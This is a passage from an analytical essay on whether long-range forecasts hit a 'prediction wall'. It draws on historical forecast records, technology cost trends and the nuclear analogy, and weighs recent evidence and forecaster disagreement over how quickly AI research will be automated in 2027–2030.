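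The nuclear result rests on only three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Specialists gave each a 71 to 75 per cent chance over 25 years, while other forecasters gave them just over 50 per cent. Specialists also gave Iran 52 per cent, slightly more than the others did, but it had not tested a weapon by 2022. A group's better score can also depend on nothing extraordinary happening. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years at 5 per cent, compared with 13 per cent among the rest. The specialists scored better because no such war happened. If one had, they would have scored worse, with an average Brier score of 0.85 against the others' 0.73.

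The error on borders more than doubled between 10 and 25 years, but the questions also got harder, because 23 per cent of the borders and states had changed after 25 years, up from 13 per cent after 10. The increase is therefore not clear evidence of a prediction wall. Forecasters' error was about a third lower than the base rate's at 5 and 10 years, and about an eighth lower at 25. Three horizons are too few to show whether this advantage shrank gradually. Tetlock and colleagues fitted smooth curves and projected that border forecasts would do no better than always answering 50 per cent after a little over 50 years. Because the curves are smooth by construction, they can't show whether accuracy drops suddenly at some point.

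### Two decades of falling costs

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used cost records to test forecasts at every horizon from 1 to 20 years. They collected yearly costs for 66 technologies and kept the 53 with a clear downward trend, including transistors, solar panels, polystyrene and Japanese beer. For each past year, they used only the data available at the time, calculated the average rate of change over the previous five years and extended it. This gave 6,391 forecasts that they could check against actual costs.

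In their model, the squared error, measured on a logarithmic scale, grows roughly in proportion to

τ + τ²/m,

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term is the accumulated shocks of a random walk, and the second comes from misjudging the trend.

With five past changes in the record (m = 5), the formula gives 1.2 at one year, 10 at five years, 30 at ten and 100 at twenty. The typical error is proportional to the square root of these figures, so it is about nine times as large at twenty years as at one. A longer record of 16 past changes reduces the figure at twenty years from 100 to 45, and the typical error by a third.

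The squared errors were about twice as large as the simplest version of the model predicts, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the model matched the errors closely at nearly every horizon, and the errors showed no sudden jump. Progress was slightly slower than forecast at the longest horizons, though few of the records were long enough to test them.

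The researchers pooled forecasts from many starting years, so their average could hide a prediction wall. But forecasts that crossed a wall would have had enormous errors, and extreme errors were only slightly more common than ordinary random variation would produce. Several technologies did have structural breaks, which made some forecasts worse but did not make the method useless.

However, the choice of technologies makes the method look more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond selected the improving technologies using each one's whole record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. They dropped 13 technologies, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. For several decades, expert forecasts of that cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three.

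Their forecast for solar panels is a fairer test because the outcome was still unknown. Panels cost 82 cents per watt of capacity in 2013, and the price had been falling by about 10 per cent a year. Their formula implies a central estimate of 27 cents for 2024, with a 95 per cent range from about 6 cents to $1.28. By then, wholesale panels sold for roughly 10 cents, which was within the range but well below the central estimate. A range that wide may frustrate an investor, but it still excludes many possible prices.

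### Why the evidence is so thin

Muehlhauser searched for large collections of old forecasts made at least ten years ahead, and commissioned a new study of such forecasts. He concluded that it was difficult to learn much from any of them. Many forecasts were too vague to score. Others were precise, but nobody had kept the figures needed to score them. For example, one forecast from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, but sources define city boundaries differently and don't all give a figure for that year.

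Few forecasters stated probabilities. Words such as "likely" are a poor substitute, because people interpret them very differently. In 1961 American military chiefs told President Kennedy that the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had a "fair chance" of success. The officer who wrote that phrase later said he had meant odds of about three to one against.

We can also rarely tell how hard a forecast was. Two of the precise forecasts that Muehlhauser quotes turned out quite well. A 1972 forecast said that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000, and the true figure was about 370. A 1980 forecast of 6.35 billion people in 2000 was about 4 per cent too high. But both quantities had been rising steadily, so extending the trend might have worked as well. To measure the forecasters' skill, we would need to compare their results with those of that simple method.

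The forecasts people remember are not a fair sample, as with predictions about the bomb. Muehlhauser noticed that believers in long-range forecasting usually cite a few successes, while sceptics cite a few failures. Forecasters also had little reason to be careful, since even the best-known studies seldom included a plan to check the results.

Scoring old predictions by hand is slow, but automation may speed it up. Spicer (2025), in *Who's track record of AI predictions would you like to see evaluated?*, reported promising early results from automating parts of Arb's method. Faster scoring would allow larger and less selective samples, but it can't recover probabilities that forecasters never recorded.

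### Has any record crossed a break?

No scored record of forecasts covers a historical break well enough to show whether accuracy drops suddenly at the break or declines gradually the further ahead people forecast. To test this for 1945, we would need forecasts from people who gave probabilities on the same kinds of question every few years from about 1930 to 1960, and nobody is known to have collected them.

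Kahn and Wiener's list covers a period that includes the arrival of the microprocessor and the end of the Cold War. 45 per cent of their forecasts came true, which makes it hard to believe that technology became completely unpredictable during that period. But nearly all the forecasts have the same starting date and deadline, so they can't show when accuracy fell. The cost records cover the right range of forecast horizons, but they measure only prices, and a price can fall smoothly while the product changes society in ways nobody expected.

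The 1988 forecasts come closest, since the Soviet Union broke up only three years later. But the published scores combine them with the 1997 forecasts, so the effect of the breakup is hard to isolate. Only four of the 13 people who made the 1988 forecasts were specialists. A bigger problem is that nobody asked them about borders, the subject on which the Soviet collapse mattered most. The list of possible nuclear states they were given also left out Ukraine and Kazakhstan, which both had Soviet nuclear weapons on their territory at independence in 1991. The researchers added the two countries in 1997, after both had given up the weapons.

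## Does the argument hold for artificial intelligence?

Artificial intelligence now has something close to a regular record of forecasters' probabilities, which nobody kept for the years before and after 1945. Forecasters have named dates and stated odds for decades, and some of the deadlines have passed. Early forecasters mostly overestimated how quickly the field would advance, but since about 2022 forecasters have more often underestimated it.

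### Deadlines that have passed

The American historian Henry Adams noticed in 1904 that coal output kept doubling and turned this into a "Law of Acceleration," which he later extended to thought. By 1909, according to Fisher and Severini, he expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. I. J. Good wrote in the 1960s that people would more probably than not build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Neither forecast came true.

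Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 has four years left. He named exact years because a critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising results within the next thirty. He relied mostly on trends in computer hardware. At a 1992 workshop on thinking machines, most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that hardware as powerful as a human brain was 10 to 40 years away, which gives 2002 to 2032. Vinge (2010) reconsidered the schedule in notes for a conference talk and kept it. By then he was defining the event as the arrival of creatures that surpass people "in every intellectual and creative dimension", and no machine yet does that. His forecast has lasted better than the other two, although a 25-year window isn't very bold.

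In a more careful test, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people in 2022 for probabilities on 172 questions about threats to humanity. Some were experts and others were *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good forecasting record. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions with known answers. Four of them concerned AI performance, and the table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

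| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3 per cent | 21.4 per cent |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2 per cent | 25 per cent |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1 per cent | 43.5 per cent |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3 per cent | 8.6 per cent |

The same advance in language models lay behind all four events, so they are more like one large surprise than four separate ones. If they had been unrelated, a well-calibrated forecaster who gave each about 10 per cent would almost never see all four happen. The forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups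 expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did.

Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individually they failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events or quantities that change slowly.

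### A scenario and its revisions

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, ran the opposite risk. They published a detailed scenario in April 2025 in which machines take over programming and then AI research, and become superintelligent, all during 2027. They later added a note explaining that 2027 was their most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later. (If 2027 has a 20 per cent chance and every other year has less, 2027 is the most likely year even though the event will probably come later.)

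The AI 2027 scenario contains dated figures, so its writers can compare the pace of real progress with the pace they predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress was moving at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the events of the scenario's decisive year, originally set 21 to 33 months after publication, would take place about 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. With more data, they raised the estimate to 75 per cent.

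Kokotajlo's forecast dates have moved both earlier and later. The table combines dates from the scenario, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). An "automated coder" is an AI that a leading company would give up its human programmers to keep. A "superhuman AI researcher" is roughly an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best researchers working without AI.

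| Forecast made | Milestone | Date given |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Artificial general intelligence | 2027 as the most likely year |
| Around January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Even odds before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |

After the dates moved later, Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that the United States had built its AI policy around a fantasy. The dates then moved earlier. A forecast can reasonably change direction, since a forecaster who knows which way the next revision will go should already have made it. But a forecaster whose central estimate moves by two years within twelve months should give a wide range of dates, and readers should pay more attention to that range than to the latest headline.

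### Late, or wrong about what follows

An error about timing is easier to correct than an error about consequences. Suppose a ferry company expects a bridge to open in 2030 and take away its passengers. If the bridge opens in 2027 instead, the company can bring its plans forward. But if the bridge attracts so many tourists that the ferry gains passengers, the company needs different plans, whenever the bridge opens.

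*AI 2027* contains both kinds of error. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) judged in August that progress was running at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's speed, an error of months. It rated the chapter on early 2026, which covers the automation of programming, as very accurate. The scenario put Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones, and the gap on one index was about four months.

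They did worse on how people would respond. In the scenario, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026 and prioritizes acquiring computing power, but they saw no sign of either. Their largest numerical miss was on public attention to AI, which had not risen at all in the survey they had chosen to measure it, though they suspected the survey was a poor measure. Forecasters of the nuclear age were also better on technology than on politics. But this is one scenario graded by its own writers, so it adds only a little evidence for that pattern.

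The 2022 tournament has hardly tested forecasts of consequences yet. Its next batch of questions, due in 2030, covers the share of people in work and the share of the American economy that comes from software and information services. The institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-range questions and their estimates of the danger from AI by 2100, so knowing who was right about the olympiad doesn't tell us whom to believe about what superintelligence would do.

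### Has progress left its trend?

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, November 2026) reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2, which was up from the previous record of 169 and above the earlier trend.

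AI Impacts' method gives a rough estimate of the jump's size. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the index at 161 in mid-August, after a rise of 13 points in just under three months. At the trend rate of 14 points a year, that rise would have taken about 11 months, so the jump put AI about eight months ahead of its trend. By the same method, nuclear weapons put explosives about 7,000 years ahead of theirs. Evidence that AI has broken with its past trend will have to come from a lasting change in its rate of progress.

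METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, found signs that AI was speeding up its own development. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes METR's study of Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the change, and attributed around 80 per cent of it to the use of AI in research. In staff polls, users of the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, but METR considered this very weak evidence.

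Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, because it might help competitors. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it is hard to tell exactly how much, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

A single jump can also look like a faster rate of increase. For example, an index might have stood at 150 in October 2025 and been rising by 14 points a year.

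| | Old trend | One jump, then the old rate | Doubled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| April 2026 | 157 | 171 | 164 |
| October 2026 | 164 | 178 | 178 |
| October 2027 | 178 | 192 | 206 |

Comparing only the two Octobers shows two years of progress in one year for both of the last two columns, but those columns imply very different futures. According to TheZvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's public models alone fit a single jump with the arrival of a model called Mythos. The points for unreleased models fit a faster rate better. Most of the evidence against a single jump therefore comes from models that the public can't use.

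METR also cautioned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate general improvement. It added that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, part of the acceleration is a return to an earlier, faster rate.

The index's scale is partly a matter of convention, and equal steps on it need not be equally hard or equally useful. According to the August update, the leading company's revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points, so steady gains on the index have coincided with exponential growth in revenue. A plot of a different quantity might show a larger change of speed in 2026, or none.

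The index could return to its old growth rate of 14 points a year and keep its lead over the old trend, or it could return to the trend line itself. Because a record score can't fall, returning to the line would require the record to stand still until the trend caught up. The old trend would have put the record at about 164 in November 2026, ten points below the actual one, so catching up would take until about the summer of 2027. A pause of only a few months could be either the start of such a return or an ordinary gap between models.

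AI shows some of Makrehchi's signs of a real break but not others. Simple trend models have recently underestimated progress, and METR saw no shortage of computing power, data or ideas that would stop progress within the next 12 months, although it had little confidence in that conclusion. But human researchers still run AI research and mostly use AI as an assistant, so the systems are not yet improving themselves without oversight.

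### From a speed-up to a date

Small differences in reading this evidence produce large differences in dates. The August update contains a simple model of the automated coder. Let u be the factor by which AI now speeds up programmers at the leading companies, so that u − 1 is the gain. Suppose the gain doubles every d months, and the automated coder arrives when the factor reaches 20. The wait in months is then

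d × log₂(19 ÷ (u − 1)).

Kokotajlo's central guesses were u = 2 and d = 5. With these values, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months from August 2026. Other values of u are easy to defend. A METR study found speed-ups between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought these estimates were too low because enthusiasts had avoided taking part. A survey of Anthropic's staff in April gave an average of about 4.

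| Speed-up in August 2026 | Gain doubles every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | Mid-2028 | Spring 2029 | Early 2032 |
| 2 times | Late 2027 | Spring 2028 | Early 2030 |
| 4 times | Spring 2027 | Autumn 2027 | Late 2028 |

The dates span nearly five years, even though every cell uses the same formula and the same target. The target is also uncertain, and the doubling time may not stay constant.

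Lifland and colleagues brought their dates forward mainly because of METR's report. They calculated that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, which put this measure five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, they had estimated the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 per cent, even with their most aggressive model. They then extrapolated in several ways to a superhuman AI researcher and got dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The methods agree fairly well, but most depend on the same report, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

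The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that progress was speeding up but thought some people had overreacted. His *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half. He also asks why people needed METR to tell them what the companies had been announcing for months. He argues that a plan that works only if the crucial events come in 2027 is as bad as one that works only if they don't.

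### Who expects what

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had earlier put superintelligence most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. Computers can often check results in both mathematics and AI research, but the argument from mathematics is weaker for fields such as diplomacy, where nobody can quickly test whether a treaty will hold.

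Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. Lifland and colleagues put the chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent.

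These questions differ in wording and deadline, but we can estimate how much the next two years could settle by treating them as one question and taking 50 per cent as the forecast of Lifland and colleagues. Somebody who had trusted both sides equally should then favour Lifland and colleagues by 5 to 2 if such AI arrives in time, but Erdil by only 8 to 5 if it doesn't, so neither result would discredit the side that was wrong.

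A much larger group gave later dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform nine-tenths of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's report, and the milestone is demanding because AI could miss it by falling short in a single occupation. Superforecasters' record on the olympiad is a reason to suspect that 2047 is too late, but their record on hydrogen shows that we can't correct every technological forecast in the same direction.

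In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to improve quickly but to transform society only as fast as people and organisations can change. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that a computer can check and on open-ended ones. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* offers some evidence of this gap from inside the AI companies. The length of the real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete four times out of five grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or extrapolated benchmarks implied. Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, the company that METR studied.

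Kapoor and his colleagues could be right even if Patel is right about the machines. A hospital might have software that diagnoses better than its doctors and still spend years on approval, insurance, retraining and deciding who is to blame for mistakes. Forecasts of hospitals would stay useful long after forecasts of software had become vague. This defence weakens if machines start to reorganise institutions themselves, or if new companies without established routines replace the existing ones.

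### Two different nuclear analogies

Grace pointed out that people mix up two events when they compare AI with nuclear weapons, as they often do to suggest that AI might arrive abruptly. One is the jump in explosive power in 1945, when weapons moved from chemical to nuclear energy. The other is the chain reaction in a single pile of uranium. Adding material has very little effect until the pile reaches a critical mass, and then the reaction grows much faster than the people who assembled it can act.

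The idea of an intelligence explosion resembles a nuclear chain reaction, but Grace saw no obvious equivalent in AI of the gap between chemical and nuclear energy. She also argued that the chain reaction did not cause the jump in explosive power, since older explosives depend on chain reactions too. The history of 1945 is therefore poor evidence that AI will suddenly leap ahead of its trend. The recent jump in Epoch's index was small, which fits her view.

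The uranium pile is a strange example of a prediction wall, because physicists could predict the threshold. If each neutron leads on average to k new ones, and k is below 1, a single neutron produces a total of 1 ÷ (1 − k) neutrons, counting itself. That is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. The inverse of this total is 1 − k, which falls to zero as the pile approaches the critical size. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team took measurements as they stacked the first reactor, and correctly predicted that it would become critical at about the 57th layer.

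Someone could extrapolate AI progress in the same way, but the resulting date would be unreliable. Suppose each improvement that people make leads, through better AI assistants, to k further improvements, so that the overall speed-up is 1 ÷ (1 − k). Lifland and colleagues consider a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November. The inverses are 0.83 and 0.59, and a straight line through them reaches zero around the beginning of 2028. Any two points on a rising series give a date like this, as the history of population shows. Fermi had many measurements of a process whose physics he understood, whereas AI researchers have a few rough estimates and don't know whether improvements will become harder to find as fast as the assistants get better.

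Ord recommended the bomb as a case study for spotting dangers in the development of AI, but not for predicting how that development will go. He noted that today's powers are not fighting a total war, that AI is not itself a weapon, and that companies or universities may lead the work instead of governments. He also thought chance could make events go differently even under identical conditions.

Some of his lessons apply to forecasting. He drew a diagram of everything a bomb required and marked where a project needed all of several steps and where any one would do. A project could use either uranium-235 or plutonium, for example, and could enrich uranium in several ways. If two independent routes each have a 50 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 75 per cent. It can therefore be easier to predict that a technology will arrive than to predict how. Vinge used similar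 reasoning in 2010, when he said that one of the strongest arguments for expecting superhuman intelligence was the breadth of research that might lead to it. Vinge was less successful at predicting the route. In 1993 he thought that enhancing people would be much easier than building pure AI, though researchers who work with AI assistants are enhanced to some extent.

Ord also shows how much the date depended on politics, which could not have been predicted from physics alone. For three years, a badly run committee oversaw the American project, and its chairman filed away a crucial British report without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. Once the government committed itself to the project, it spent more than a hundred times as much in three years as it had in the previous three.

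The analogy between AI and nuclear weapons is weakest on control. Makrehchi compares their risks because both could be catastrophic and irreversible. But a bomb needs rare material and large factories, while anyone can copy a trained model cheaply once its files are public. A few governments largely limited the spread of nuclear weapons. Forecasters who count on them to do the same with AI assume a similar bottleneck, which may exist for advanced chips but not for copies of a public model.

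### Is it inevitable?

Vinge wrote in 1993 that if the singularity can happen, it will, because any country that banned automation would only ensure that another got it first. Kurzweil reached a similar conclusion from history. He argued that each technology follows an S-curve, but a new, steeper curve begins before the old one levels off, so overall progress stays exponential. Fisher and Severini call this a strong form of the belief that AI will transform society. Bostrom held a weaker form, which depended on technological trends continuing and superintelligence being feasible. He thought both conditions were likely but not guaranteed.

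Fisher and Severini object that the strong form carries a heavy burden of proof, because it needs assumptions about how history works that no knowledge of computers can supply. A long series of overlapping S-curves shows that a new technology has usually arrived in time, but it doesn't guarantee that the next one will. Fisher and Severini also warn that belief in inevitability puts pressure on people to be first. If every company thinks its rivals will build superintelligence anyway, each has a reason to hurry, which makes the forecast more likely to come true.

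They published their argument in January 2025, and later events have somewhat weakened part of it. They held that the dispute was mainly about history and philosophy, but Patel and Lifland and colleagues have since moved their forecasts by years because of what machines did. But Erdil still put full automation at 2040 three weeks after METR's report, so measurements haven't settled the disagreement.

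The argument from competition now faces a test. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a worldwide voluntary slowdown. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia opposed it. Supporting a slowdown is easy until somebody has to go first, so this is weak evidence against Vinge. But forecasters can no longer safely assume that nobody will ever agree to slow down.

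### What forecasters can still use

One response is to forecast under a stated condition. Since August 2026 the AI Futures group has given dates that assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A reader can then add a separate judgement about politics. For example, a superhuman researcher might have a 60 per cent chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown and a 10 per cent chance with one. If the chance of a slowdown is 30 per cent, the overall chance is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 10 = 45 per cent. However, nobody can properly score the 60 per cent forecast if governments or companies do slow down.

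Physical limits also narrow the range. An advanced chip factory takes years to build, so the factories already under construction set a rough ceiling on the number of chips in the near future, much as the number of people alive today limits the number of pensioners in 50 years. Software can change faster, but a better training method has no effect until someone uses it to train a model. When the AI Futures group added this step to its forecasting model in August, its estimated probability of a very fast take-off fell.

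Scenarios are useful when forecasters can't assign reliable probabilities. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) still considered a singularity the most likely outcome short of catastrophe, but described what the world might look like without one. He imagined an "Age of Failed Dreams", in which larger and larger software projects fail, demand for faster hardware disappears, and Moore's law ends for lack of customers. Forecasters can use such a scenario to identify what to watch for. Nearly twenty years later, companies are buying as much AI hardware as they can get, so this scenario has become much less plausible.

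In his 1993 essay, Vinge named developments that would point towards a singularity, including technological unemployment, and others that would point away from one. He again suggested signs of both kinds in his 1998 replies to critics.

| Sign | Meaning for Vinge | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers get results from very powerful hardware by non-deterministic methods that resemble biology | A singularity is probably coming | Yes. Developers train neural networks instead of writing out their behaviour |
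| The best research groups have no crippling shortage of scientists and engineers | It is developing | Partly. AI does more of the work, but people still direct it |
| Lasting technological unemployment, not just jobs moving between industries | It is developing | Not established |
| Large software remains ordinary engineering and keeps failing | It is probably not coming | No, at least for AI |

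He predicted the first sign well, including its timing. He wrote that the most powerful systems might best be described in biological terms in ten or fifteen years, and neural networks began winning major image recognition competitions in 2012. The unemployment sign is harder to interpret, because a recession or a change in interest rates can also keep people out of work for years.

In describing how progress might fail, Vinge joked that the effectiveness of software might grow only with the logarithm of hardware power, so that each equal step would need, say, ten times as much computing. He expected such a law to lead to stagnation. The AI Futures model assumes almost exactly this relationship, with each tenfold increase in training computation adding the same number of points to Epoch's index. Yet the index has kept rising, because companies have kept multiplying their hardware and the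 logarithm of something that grows exponentially is a straight line. Under this relationship, progress would stagnate only if companies stopped multiplying their hardware.

Early signs help only if people see them in time. Vinge expected the triggering event to come as a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers, who might protest that they had only been adjusting some parameters. The public may find out even later. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, and most outsiders first heard about them when METR published its report in November.
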